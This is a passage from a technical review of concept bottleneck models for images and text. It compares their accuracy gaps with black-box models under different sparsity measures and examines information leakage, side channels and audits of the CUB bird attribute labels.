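The CBM is about as accurate as the sparse black box on average, and more accurate on three datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues take this as a sign that using concepts does not reduce accuracy. But the comparison favors the CBM, because each of its concept scores is already a weighted sum of all the backbone's features, so 30 concept scores can carry much more information than 30 single features. The gap between the CBM and the ordinary black box is the safer measure of how much accuracy a user loses.

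A concept list written by a language model is not necessarily worse than one written by people. On CUB, the post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the human attribute list and reached 59.6% accuracy, almost 15 points below the label-free CBM, which used a language model's list. The two methods also differ in how they learn the concepts and fit the readout, so the list may explain only part of the difference.

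### Why accuracies compare only at equal sparsity

The label-free CBM's small gaps depend on its 25 to 35 concepts per class. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) retrained the same kind of model with an average of five concepts per class. Accuracy fell from 74.3% to 53.5% on CUB and from 72.0% to 60.3% on ImageNet. The gap on CUB grew from about 2 points to 23 with no change in method or type of backbone.

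A reader can check five concepts but would struggle to check 200. The number of concepts also affects accuracy, because each concept's score gives the readout another measurement of the backbone's features, whatever the concept is called. Even random concepts approach the black box's accuracy when there are enough of them. A paper can therefore report a smaller gap by allowing its own model more concepts than a rival's, without having found better ones.

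Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC) as a common measure. It is the average number of nonzero coefficients per class:

NEC = (1/R) Σ_r Σ_k 1[W_rk ≠ 0]

Here R is the number of classes, and the bracket equals 1 if the coefficient between concept k and class r is nonzero and 0 otherwise. To reach a target such as NEC = 5, they start with the strongest penalty on the coefficients, which leaves the fewest nonzero, and relax it step by step until the number of nonzero coefficients is about right. They then remove any surplus by deleting the smallest coefficients.

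Displaying only the five largest coefficients of a dense readout can leave out concepts that decide many of its predictions. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the top five coefficients per class from trained bird models, 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions changed, as did 81% of those from the CLIP-based model of Yang and colleagues.

De Santis and colleagues object that NEC is too strict when there are few classes. With the seven classes of skin lesion, NEC = 5 leaves at most 35 concepts for the whole task. A varied class may need many concepts even if each image needs only a few. A pineapple in a field and a peeled one look quite different, for example, yet ImageNet puts them in the same class. De Santis and colleagues therefore count concepts per decision. The absolute contribution of concept k to class r for image x is

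u_rk(x) = |c_k(x) · W_rk|

For each image and class, they sort these contributions from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach a share τ of their total, usually 95%. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average of that count over all images and classes:

NCC_τ = average over x and r of the smallest κ for which the κ largest u_rk(x) add up to at least τ · Σ_k u_rk(x)

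Suppose a readout has only two classes, with six nonzero coefficients for "pineapple" and four for "lemon". Its NEC is (6 + 4)/2 = 5. For a photograph of a peeled pineapple, the absolute contributions might be:

| Class | Absolute contributions | Total | 95% of total | Concepts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 4.0, 3.0, 2.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 3 |
| Lemon | 3.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2 |

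The count for this photograph is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, half the NEC. A low NCC keeps single explanations short, but the complete readout can still have dozens of coefficients per class, and anyone auditing the whole model has to read them all.

A comparison at equal sparsity is still unfair if the concept labels reveal the class. Srivastava and colleagues used a language model to list visual features of each class and an object detector to look for them in the training images. At NEC = 5 their model reached 75.8% on CUB and 73.2% on ImageNet, which is 0.9 and 3.0 points below the black-box accuracies that Oikarinen and colleagues report for the same backbones. But the detector looked for a class's features only in images of that class. If "pointed crest" is marked as present only in photographs of cardinals, learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the class "cardinal". De Santis and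 colleagues found that random words did about as well under this procedure. When they ran the detector on every bird photograph for every concept, accuracy at NCC = 5 was 69.1%.

### Concepts taken from the black-box model

De Santis and colleagues compared their mechanistic CBM with three other methods at NCC = 5. The mechanistic CBM learns GPT-4.1's labels for patterns in a black-box model's features.

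| Model | CUB | Skin lesions (ISIC) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Object-detector CBM, every concept sought in every image | 69.1% | 64.6% | not run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP backbone | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, smaller CLIP backbone | 38.2% | 35.4% | 46.7% |

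The mechanistic CBM trails the black-box model by 3.0 points on birds, 6.6 on skin lesions and 4.0 on ImageNet. Both models use the same frozen backbone, so none of this loss comes from weaker features. The Discover-then-Name gaps combine the cost of interpretability with the effect of a different backbone, because that method works only with CLIP backbones and the black-box model in the table doesn't use one.

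Loosening the sparsity limit reduces the loss. When De Santis and colleagues averaged accuracy over NCC = 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, the mechanistic CBM's gap was 3.9 points on skin lesions, down from 6.6 at NCC = 5, and 2.5 points on birds, down from 3.0. Some of this recovery may be leakage, since random words give nearly the same accuracy as the real concepts on CUB from about NCC = 10. The figures at NCC = 5 are therefore better evidence of how much accuracy the named concepts can provide.

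The method has an advantage partly because its concepts are easier to learn. De Santis and colleagues measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that the encoder scores a random image with the concept above a random image without it, where guessing gives 50%. The mechanistic CBM averages 90% on birds and 81% on skin lesions, compared with 62% and 73% for the object-detector CBM. Each method is scored against its own machine-made labels, so a high value shows that a concept is learnable and consistent but doesn't show that it is named correctly.

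The skin-lesion gap may also mislead because the dataset is heavily unbalanced, so a model can score well by favoring the common diagnoses. On balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions over the seven classes, the black box reaches 75.4% and the mechanistic CBM 70.1%, a gap of 5.2 points. The language-model lists also suit this task poorly because they include properties that no image can show and things absent from the data, such as "medical report".

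The extra accuracy required naming and labeling that cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. The object-detector method would have needed about 300 days on a single graphics processor to search all of ImageNet for every concept, so the table has no figure for it.

### Selecting concepts to match a black-box model

Stammer and colleagues report much smaller gaps with AnyBottle, which selects its concepts by comparing a growing CBM, the student, with a black-box teacher. The teacher is a two-layer network trained on the frozen features of an image backbone. A sparse autoencoder on the same backbone supplies 8,192 candidate concepts. It scores them separately on each small patch of an image, and the method keeps each candidate's highest score. Selection then runs in rounds:

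1. Fit the teacher's outputs as a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far plus a constant. The part that the sum fails to reproduce is the residual.
2. Take the 200 images with the largest residuals and find the patches that strongly influenced the teacher's output but not the student's.
3. Shortlist up to 30 candidates that are active on those patches in several images.
4. Score each shortlisted candidate by how well it lines up with the residual, and add the best one.
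5. Retrain the student on the enlarged set and begin the next round.

The rounds end when the student comes within 0.1 points of the teacher on held-out data, when progress stalls, or when a preset limit is reached. The score in step 4 is

s_j = ‖c_j · R‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists candidate j's activations over all images and R holds the residuals. Suppose there is one output and four images, with residuals of 2, 1, −1 and −2. A candidate that is active with strength 1 on the first two images scores 3/√2 = 2.1. One that is active only on the first scores 2, and one that is equally active on all four scores 0, because it can't tell the images apart. The method adds the first candidate. Dividing by ‖c_j‖ ensures that a candidate doesn't win just because its activations are large.

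After selection, Stammer and colleagues train the final readout on the true labels. At each training step they keep only the first few concepts discovered, varying the number, so the finished readout can stop early on an easy image. On three of the datasets, 27 or fewer concepts give 90% of the model's full accuracy.

The following gaps use balanced accuracy. A negative value means that the CBM beat its teacher.

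| Dataset | Concepts selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 easily distinguished classes) | 34 | −0.3 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | 1.8 |
| 15 kinds of vehicle and machine | 110 | −0.3 |
| 20 mixed animals and machines | 76 | 0.3 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | −1.1 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | 2.2 |
| **Average** | **145** | **0.4** |

The selection procedure accounts for much of this. Random selection gave an average gap of 2.1 points with 231 concepts. Adapting the autoencoder to each task mattered even more on the skin lesions. Stammer and colleagues fine-tuned it so that the teacher would make the same predictions from the reconstructed features as from the originals. Without this step, the skin-lesion gap was 12.4 points. The fine-tuning in effect optimized the pool of candidate concepts to preserve the black box's decisions before anyone named a concept.

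AnyBottle's average gap of 0.4 points is not directly comparable with the mechanistic CBM's 3 to 7 points. AnyBottle's teacher is a small network on frozen features, which is a lower standard than a network with all its layers trained on the task, like the one in De Santis and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment. The 145 concepts are also the whole vocabulary, and every class can use all of them, whereas an NCC of 5 limits how many concepts contribute to a single decision. The result does show that a small selected vocabulary can replace a small unrestricted network on the same features with almost no loss of accuracy.

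Stammer and colleagues repeated the experiment with hard concept scores, which allow less leakage. With about 200 concepts, the accuracy gap then averages 0.9 points over the six datasets. Most of the increase comes from the skin lesion dataset, where the gap grows to 4.6 points.

### Distillation and stronger backbones

AnyBottle uses its teacher to guide the choice of concepts, whereas Tapli and colleagues keep the concept list fixed and use a teacher to improve the coefficients, a technique called distillation. Their teacher is a linear probe on the same features. For a photograph labeled "husky", the probe might give 60% to husky and 35% to Eskimo dog, which adds information about how alike the two classes look. The readout's training loss combines the error on the true labels, a penalty on the coefficients, and a term that grows as the readout's outputs differ more from the probe's.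 Before comparing the readout's outputs with the probe's, Tapli and colleagues divide the logits by a number called the temperature, which raises the probabilities of the less likely classes.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, distillation raised the CBM's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%. The probe reached 91.3%, so the gap shrank by about a third, from 9.0 to 5.8 points. On Places365, distillation raised the CBM's accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%. The probe reached 47.3%, so the 13.7-point gap shrank by only about an eighth.

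The remaining gap of 11.9 points on Places365 is more than twice the label-free CBM's 4.9, even though both models use GPT-3 concepts and the same type of backbone. The label-free CBM lacks the nonlinear step that keeps Tapli and colleagues' readout from rebuilding a linear probe. Its gap may be smaller partly because of leakage, where features pass through the concept layer regardless of the concepts' names. The two models also learn their concept scores from different vision-language models and differ in sparsity, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from leakage. Tapli and colleagues caution that their distilled models also still need to be tested for it.

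A stronger backbone narrows the gap in percentage points but hardly changes the relative increase in errors. With an older ResNet backbone and concept scores from the vision-language model SigLIP, the CBM reached 90.1% on the ImageNet subset and the probe 91.3%, a gap of 1.2 points. With Perception Encoder, a recent backbone, the figures were 96.1% and 96.6%, a gap of 0.4 points. But the probe also makes fewer errors with the stronger backbone, so the bottleneck still increased the number of errors by about 12%, compared with about 14% on ResNet. The gap on ResNet also depended on which model supplied the concept scores, ranging from 1.2 points with SigLIP to 5.7 with SAIL.

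### Text classifiers

For text, Stammer and colleagues replaced the image backbone with Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, and again trained a small network on its frozen features as the teacher. The tasks were to sort news articles into four topics (AG News) and to decide whether a sentence from a medical abstract gives the background, objective, methods, results or conclusion (PubMed). AnyBottle reached 90.4% on the news with 94 concepts, 0.2 points below its teacher, and 76.0% on the medical sentences with 100 concepts, within 0.1 points of its teacher. A linear probe on the full autoencoder used more than 25,000 active features for each task but did no better on the news and 2.5 points worse on the medical sentences.

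These small gaps are weak evidence that people can understand the 94 or 100 concepts. To test this, a language model described each concept from the documents that activated it most, then used only the description to predict how strongly other documents would activate it. The correlation between predicted and actual activation averaged 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medicine, so the descriptions only partly captured the concepts.

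A second pair of experiments shows how a weak black box can produce an impressive gap. The teacher was a smaller Gemma model prompted to name the class, with no training on the task. On the medical sentences it was right about 28% of the time, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. AnyBottle reached 43.8%, a gap of −15.9 points. It could beat its teacher because its readout was trained on the true labels. But a linear probe on the full autoencoder reached 70.9%, so the weak teacher had led to a poor selection of concepts.

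Text models can also start from a list of concepts in words. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), many existing methods rely on an explicit concept inventory, a list proposed by a language model, or a single concept stage near the output. Concept Bottleneck LLMs extend the approach to larger language models, for both classification and control of the generated text. One remedy for an incomplete concept list, described in the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), is to represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. A vector can register a word's several senses and has more room for information that the named concepts miss, while the final step stays linear. Another design restricts a network's internal states to a fixed vocabulary of learned codes, but its published tests cover only fairly small language models and few tasks.

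### Generative language models with a concept layer

A classifier chooses among a few labels, but a generative language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at every position, so no short list of concepts could be complete. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) therefore combined a large concept library with channels for everything the library misses. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and generates text by filling in several masked tokens at a time. An automatic annotator labeled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts.

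Just before the output layer, the model splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for the known, labeled concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for far more unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The third, the residual ε, is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so each token's logit splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped the residual during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

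Steerling-8B doesn't meet the definition of a CBM because its residual makes up for anything the concepts fail to capture. The named concepts, unnamed concepts and residual always add up to the original state, so the output layer loses no information. The experiments measure how much accuracy is lost by training a model with this structure, which could be far less than the loss from predicting with the 33,000 named concepts alone. Named and unnamed concepts together supply 88% of the absolute contributions to the logits, and the residual supplies 12%. The 88% is not broken down between named and unnamed concepts.

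To measure how much the concept layer worsens prediction, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller next-token and mask-filling models with and without the layer, using amounts of compute that varied about a thousandfold. They then fitted the prediction loss as a power of compute. For next-token models, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For mask-filling models, the figures are 11% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer worsens prediction by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale.

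Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper improvement to the concept library's fixed size, which puts the smallest concept models at the greatest disadvantage. The library takes up 89% of the parameters in a model with a ten-million-parameter backbone, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The steeper improvement therefore doesn't mean that concepts make a model learn faster. The curves fitted to the smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, slightly better than its actual loss of 2.72.

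On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in data and compute, and having less compute would by itself lower Steerling-8B's score. The matched pairs of smaller models give better evidence of the layer's effect, but only on prediction loss, not task accuracy.

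### The main results side by side

Gaps in this table are in percentage points unless marked otherwise. Rows are directly comparable only if they use the same kind of black-box model and the same measure of sparsity.

| Dataset | Black-box model | Concept source | Sparsity | Gap | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays (OAI) | Fully trained, RMSE 0.441 | Radiologists | 10 concepts in total | −0.023 RMSE | Koh and colleagues |
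| CUB | Fully trained, 82.5% | Human attributes | 112 concepts, dense readout | 2.4 (joint), 6.8 (sequential) | Koh and colleagues |
| CUB | Fully trained, 76.7% | GPT-3 | 25–35 per class | 2.4 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| CUB | Fully trained, 76.7% | GPT-3 | NCC = 5 | 18.6 | De Santis and colleagues |
| CUB | Fully trained, 76.7% | Black box's own features | NCC = 5 | 3.0 | De Santis and colleagues |
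| Skin lesions (ISIC) | Fully trained, 79.4% | Black box's own features | NCC = 5 | 6.6 | De Santis and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Fully trained, 76.1% | GPT-3 | 25–35 per class | 4.2 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Fully trained, 76.2% | Black box's own features | NCC = 5 | 4.0 | De Santis and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Linear probe, 91.3% | GPT-3, with distillation | Penalty, no fixed number | 5.8 | Tapli and colleagues |
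| Places365 | Linear probe, 47.3% | GPT-3, with distillation | Penalty, no fixed number | 11.9 | Tapli and colleagues |
| Six image datasets | Small network on frozen features | Selected autoencoder features | 145 concepts in total, on average | 0.4 | Stammer and colleagues |
| AG News | Small network on frozen features, 90.5% | Selected autoencoder features | 94 concepts in total | 0.2 | Stammer and colleagues |
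| PubMed | Small network on frozen features, 76.1% | Selected autoencoder features | 100 concepts in total | 0.0 | Stammer and colleagues |

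## Accuracy that does not come from the named concepts

A model with a small accuracy gap predicts well, but its accuracy may not come from the named concepts. Other information about the label can reach the prediction through the concept scores, which is called leakage, or through a side channel that bypasses them. A side channel is visible in the model's design, but a model with leakage looks like an ordinary CBM.

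### How a score carries a second message

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage in terms of mutual information. If C_k is the true value of concept k, Ĉ_k is the model's score for it, and Y is the label, then

task leakage: I(Ĉ_k; Y) > I(C_k; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_k; C_j) > I(C_k; C_j) for some other concept j

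A "crest" score has task leakage if it carries more information about a bird's species than the presence of a crest does. It has inter-concept leakage if it carries more information about another concept, such as beak shape, than the presence of a crest does.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a classifier that must tell cats from dogs using two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so a readout that receives only the true concept values can only guess. But the encoder can give fur a slightly higher probability than tail for photographs of cats, and do the reverse for dogs. The following numbers are invented. The readout computes the logit for "cat" as 40 × fur − 40 × tail.

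| Photograph | Fur score | Tail score | Logit for "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2 | 88% |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 | −2 | 12% |
| Dog, user sets fur to 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2 | 88% |
| Dog, user sets both to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |

Without corrections, the model classifies every photograph correctly. Each score carries one bit of information about the label, although the true concepts carry none. A user who inspects the scores sees only confident scores for the fur and the tail.

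Joint training rewards this code. If the encoder scored both concepts 0.95 on every photograph, the concept loss would be 0.10 and the task loss 0.69. Lowering one score to 0.90 adds 0.05 to the concept loss but reduces the task loss to 0.13. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, that increase in concept loss adds only 0.0005 to the total loss.

The last two rows of the table show how interventions fail. A user who sets the fur score to 1 is correct, because the dog has fur, but the model then predicts "cat". Setting both scores to 1 erases the message, so the model's prediction is only a guess.

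### Leakage without joint training

An encoder can leak even if it never learns from the task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The images included no fours or fives, so both concepts were always absent and therefore useless for the task. The researchers trained the encoder on the concept labels alone, froze it, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the encoder's two probabilities. This second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

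This happens because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it preserves some information about where the image lies relative to all the others. The "four" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, which alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The second network had two hidden layers, and a linear readout might have extracted less of this information.

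In another of their experiments, three independent yes-or-no concepts determined the label, which was "yes" if at least two of them were present. The model had names and labels for only two of the concepts. When these two agree, they determine the label, and when they differ, the label depends on the third concept. A model that uses only the true values of these two concepts can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy and an ROC-AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained CBM with two concept scores reached an ROC-AUC of 0.999. Each of its scores predicted the third concept with an ROC-AUC of about 0.75, although the concepts were independent in the data.

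Leakage can occur even when the concept list is complete, although incompleteness makes it worse. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) traces leakage to incomplete lists, but when Mahinpei and colleagues supplied all three concepts, each score still predicted the other two concepts with an ROC-AUC above 0.6.

They also tested two remedies. Giving the model a spare, unnamed unit for the missing concept didn't keep the named scores pure, and the unit didn't reliably learn that concept. Removing the correlations between concept representations also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if one score is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and a second score is its square, their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second.

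Hard scores are more effective. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the label. A model with soft scores was still highly accurate, while accuracy with hard scores fell to about 50%, as expected. However, a long enough list of hard scores can still carry information about the label even when the concepts are meaningless. Independent training also protects against this problem, because the readout learns only from true concept values and so cannot learn a code hidden in the encoder's probabilities.

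Both protections reduce accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues give two reasons. The concepts may be incomplete, and a standard encoder predicts each concept separately. Suppose an image doesn't show clearly whether an animal has fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 50%. A hard CBM that treats them as independent assigns 25% to an animal with both and 25% to an animal with neither, so half the probability goes to combinations that hardly occur. A soft readout can learn that fur and scales exclude each other. To give hard CBMs the same ability, Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts in sequence, each from the image and the concepts already predicted. Once the model has predicted fur, the probability of scales drops to nearly zero. This recovers information about how concepts combine without letting the scores carry hidden information. It can't make up for missing concepts,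 so they also add a side channel.

### Side channels and concept embeddings

The simplest side channel is a set of unnamed units alongside the concept scores. A hybrid CBM feeds both to the readout, while the residual model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues adds a separate prediction from the backbone's features. In some rule-based models, the side channel selects which of several learned logic rules to apply to the concepts. A user can read the selected rule but cannot see why the network selected it.

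A concept embedding model (CEM), a design from 2022, builds the side channel into the concepts. For each concept k, the network computes two vectors from the photograph, one for "present" (z_k⁺) and one for "absent" (z_k⁻). It also computes an ordinary concept score c_k, which mixes them:

z_k = c_k · z_k⁺ + (1 − c_k) · z_k⁻

The final step predicts the label from the mixed vectors of all concepts. If the crest score is 0.8, the "present" vector is (2, 1) and the "absent" vector is (−1, 0.5), then the mixture is 0.8 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 0.5) = (1.4, 0.9). Another photograph with the same crest score can have different vectors, and so a different mixture. A typical CEM uses 16 numbers per concept, so with 112 concepts the final step receives 1,792 numbers, but the user sees only 112 scores. When a user corrects a score to 1, the model switches to the "present" vector, which still carries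 information from the photograph.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much accuracy such side channels recover. They used a bird dataset and Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They tested each dataset with a full and a shortened concept list. The last row gives the accuracy of a linear readout that receives the true class-level concept values.

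| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Linear readout on true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The hard CBM has almost no accuracy gap with the full concept lists, but with the short lists the gap grows to 17 points on birds and 24 on animals. The CEM removes nearly all of this larger gap. The black box doesn't use the concepts, yet its accuracy differs by 4 points between the two bird tasks, so small differences in the table mean little.

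The two recoveries have different causes. On animals, the CEM is 16 points more accurate than a linear readout given the true values of the nine concepts, which is strong evidence that it uses information those concepts lack. On birds, the true values of the 22 attributes would give 84.9% accuracy, well above the CEM. The hard CBM falls short there mainly because it mispredicts attributes and has few others to offset the errors. The side channel makes up for those errors as well as for missing attributes.

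### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Accuracy doesn't show how heavily a model relies on its side channel. To measure this, Debot and Marra run the same model in two modes. In default mode it uses the side channel normally. In bottleneck mode, they replace the side channel's output with a value that doesn't depend on the photograph, such as its average over the training data, so only the concepts can distinguish one input from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of N test inputs for which both modes predict the same label:

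SIS = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i = ȳ_i]

Here ŷ_i is the default prediction and ȳ_i is the bottleneck prediction. If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the SIS is 60%.

Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this case, which is too narrow. They rely on Hoeffding's inequality, by which the probability of an error of at least ε is no more than 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this limit to 0.05 with N = 1,000 gives

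ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) = 0.043

The interval should therefore run from about 55.7% to 64.3%. Guaranteeing an error below 2 points would take about 4,600 test inputs.

Debot and Marra tested five kinds of side-channel model on MNIST-Addition and on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs. The CelebA concepts were attributes such as blond hair, and the labels were "male", "young" and "attractive". All the models used hard concept scores, which largely separates the effect of the side channel from leakage. The models had low SIS values when trained for accuracy alone. This happened even on MNIST-Addition with models flexible enough to compute the sum from the concepts, so those models used the side channel unnecessarily.

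Debot and Marra then added a training penalty on the difference between the two modes' predictions. The penalty raised the SIS, and the flexible models learned to add digits accurately without the side channel. On CelebA, the most accurate model with a linear readout reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, and the penalty shifted its largest coefficients from unnamed units to concepts such as gray hair. In other settings, accuracy generally fell as independence from the side channel increased. Two existing methods for encouraging concept use, one of which randomly switches off the side channel during training, improved the SIS less.

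A model can have a high SIS without using its concepts. For example, a model that ignores the concepts might label 80% of faces "young" through its side channel alone. In bottleneck mode it gives every face the same answer, and if that answer is "young", the SIS is 80%. The score is easier to interpret alongside the share of the most common prediction. Debot and Marra use a stricter version of the score for MNIST-Addition because its labels are so unbalanced.

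The SIS also differs from the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, which is I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X), the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. In the earlier example with 200 species, 10 pairs of which share all their attributes, the concepts lack 0.1 of 7.64 bits, so completeness is 98.7%. Completeness measures only what the concepts could contribute, so a model with this score could still ignore them all and predict from an unnamed unit. The SIS measures how often the prediction stays the same without the side channel. Neither measure can detect leakage inside the concept scores.

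### What the bird attributes can support

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined both routes on the standard bird dataset, starting with the labels. The majority-vote attributes that most CBMs learn from agree with the original annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Counting only the annotations that crowdworkers marked as certain raises agreement to just 84%.

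An encoder that recorded only what the annotators saw would therefore match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, while published models match them about 95% of the time. The models can do this by recognizing the species and predicting its usual attributes, including the color of legs that are out of sight. High concept accuracy on these labels therefore partly measures species recognition.

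Saralajew and colleagues next tested how well the attributes annotated for each photograph identify the species. They trained three types of classifier on the 112 annotations per image, without access to the pixels. The best, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing and over 70% for common CBMs and CEMs.

Saralajew and colleagues stress that the 37.5% is a reference point, not a ceiling. Only one crowdworker annotated each photograph, and some marked attributes of body parts that aren't visible. The annotations are also yes-or-no, whereas an encoder can register how curved a beak is. Better annotations might support much higher accuracy. In experiments by Marcou and colleagues, the class-level attributes identify the species perfectly, because each species has its own combination. An accuracy of 70% lies between these two results and far from both, so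 it doesn't show whether a model uses visible attributes.

### Predicting the species from the exposed scores

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether predictions bypass the concept scores by training a new linear classifier on each model's scores alone. They define the bypass gap as the model's accuracy minus this classifier's. They repeated the test with hard scores and, for the CEM, with its internal vectors.

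| Training labels | Model | Own accuracy | From soft scores | From hard scores | From internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Class-level | Joint CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | |
| Per-image | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Per-image | Joint CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | |

The CEM loses 7.2 points with class-level labels and 15.3 with per-image labels when a linear classifier predicts the species from its concept scores alone. Using its internal vectors instead recovers most or all of the loss, so the missing information is in those vectors, which users don't see. The same kind of classifier works well on the vectors, so a weak classifier is unlikely to explain the gap. The joint CBM loses less, at 3.6 and 1.0 points. It has no comparable side channel, and its losses may arise because its own readout was trained together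 with the encoder, whereas the test classifier was trained afterwards.

With class-level labels, rounding the scores lowers accuracy by less than a point in either model. Rounding therefore doesn't remove species information when the training labels encode the species. Assigning each photograph to the species whose attribute list is closest to the CEM's rounded scores gives 70.5% accuracy. With per-image labels, rounding reduces the CEM's accuracy to 38.8%, close to what the annotations themselves support.

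### How species information enters the scores

A bypass can't explain the 70% accuracy that the scores alone support. To find where that information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that predict the species only from frozen concept scores, and varied how much of the photograph each feature could cover. A feature can depend on the whole image in an ordinary backbone such as ResNet50, but only on a small square patch in a BagNet. Each concept score is the highest match over all patches, so the scores together still cover the whole bird, but no single score can combine evidence from distant parts. Except in the last row, the encoders learned only from class-level concept labels.

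| Backbone | Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Up to the whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet-33, joint training | 33 × 33 pixels | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Restricting features to 33-pixel patches reduces the accuracy with which species can be predicted from the concept scores from 72% to 43%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information comes from features that span more than a local patch. Joint training raises species accuracy by 12 points while concept accuracy falls by 20, which shows that the task loss can turn concept scores into species scores.

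Part of the 29-point drop has causes other than the loss of illegitimate information. A small patch may miss the shape of a wing or a pattern across the breast, which are both legitimate evidence for the named attributes. Replacing the backbone may also change more than the patch size, and Saralajew and colleagues don't claim that the drop shows exactly how much each cause contributes. They consider the restricted model's accuracy close to the 37.5% reference, but the same design reaches only 25.2% when it learns from per-image labels, so the match is loose.

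A standard concept score is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A longer feature vector can therefore push many concept scores toward their extremes at once. In a separate test on an ordinary CBM, fixing both lengths cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. The differences in length evidently carried information about the species that the angles did not.

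### Whether the scores follow the visible evidence

The restricted model shows exactly which patch produced each score. Saralajew and colleagues compared these patches with the marked positions of body parts, counting a patch as correct if it lay within about 34 pixels of the part in a 224-pixel image. With class-level labels, 80% of the patches for head concepts were correct, but only 18% for body concepts and 1% for tail concepts. The model often predicted the color of the body or wing from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. With per-image labels, the figures rose to 46% for the body and 8% for the tail, but fell to 59% for the head.

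They also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. If the "red wing" score depends on the wing, it should drop when the wing is blurred. In the CEM, the average score dropped by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 for a blur in a random place. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user watching the concept scores would have seen almost nothing to explain the change.

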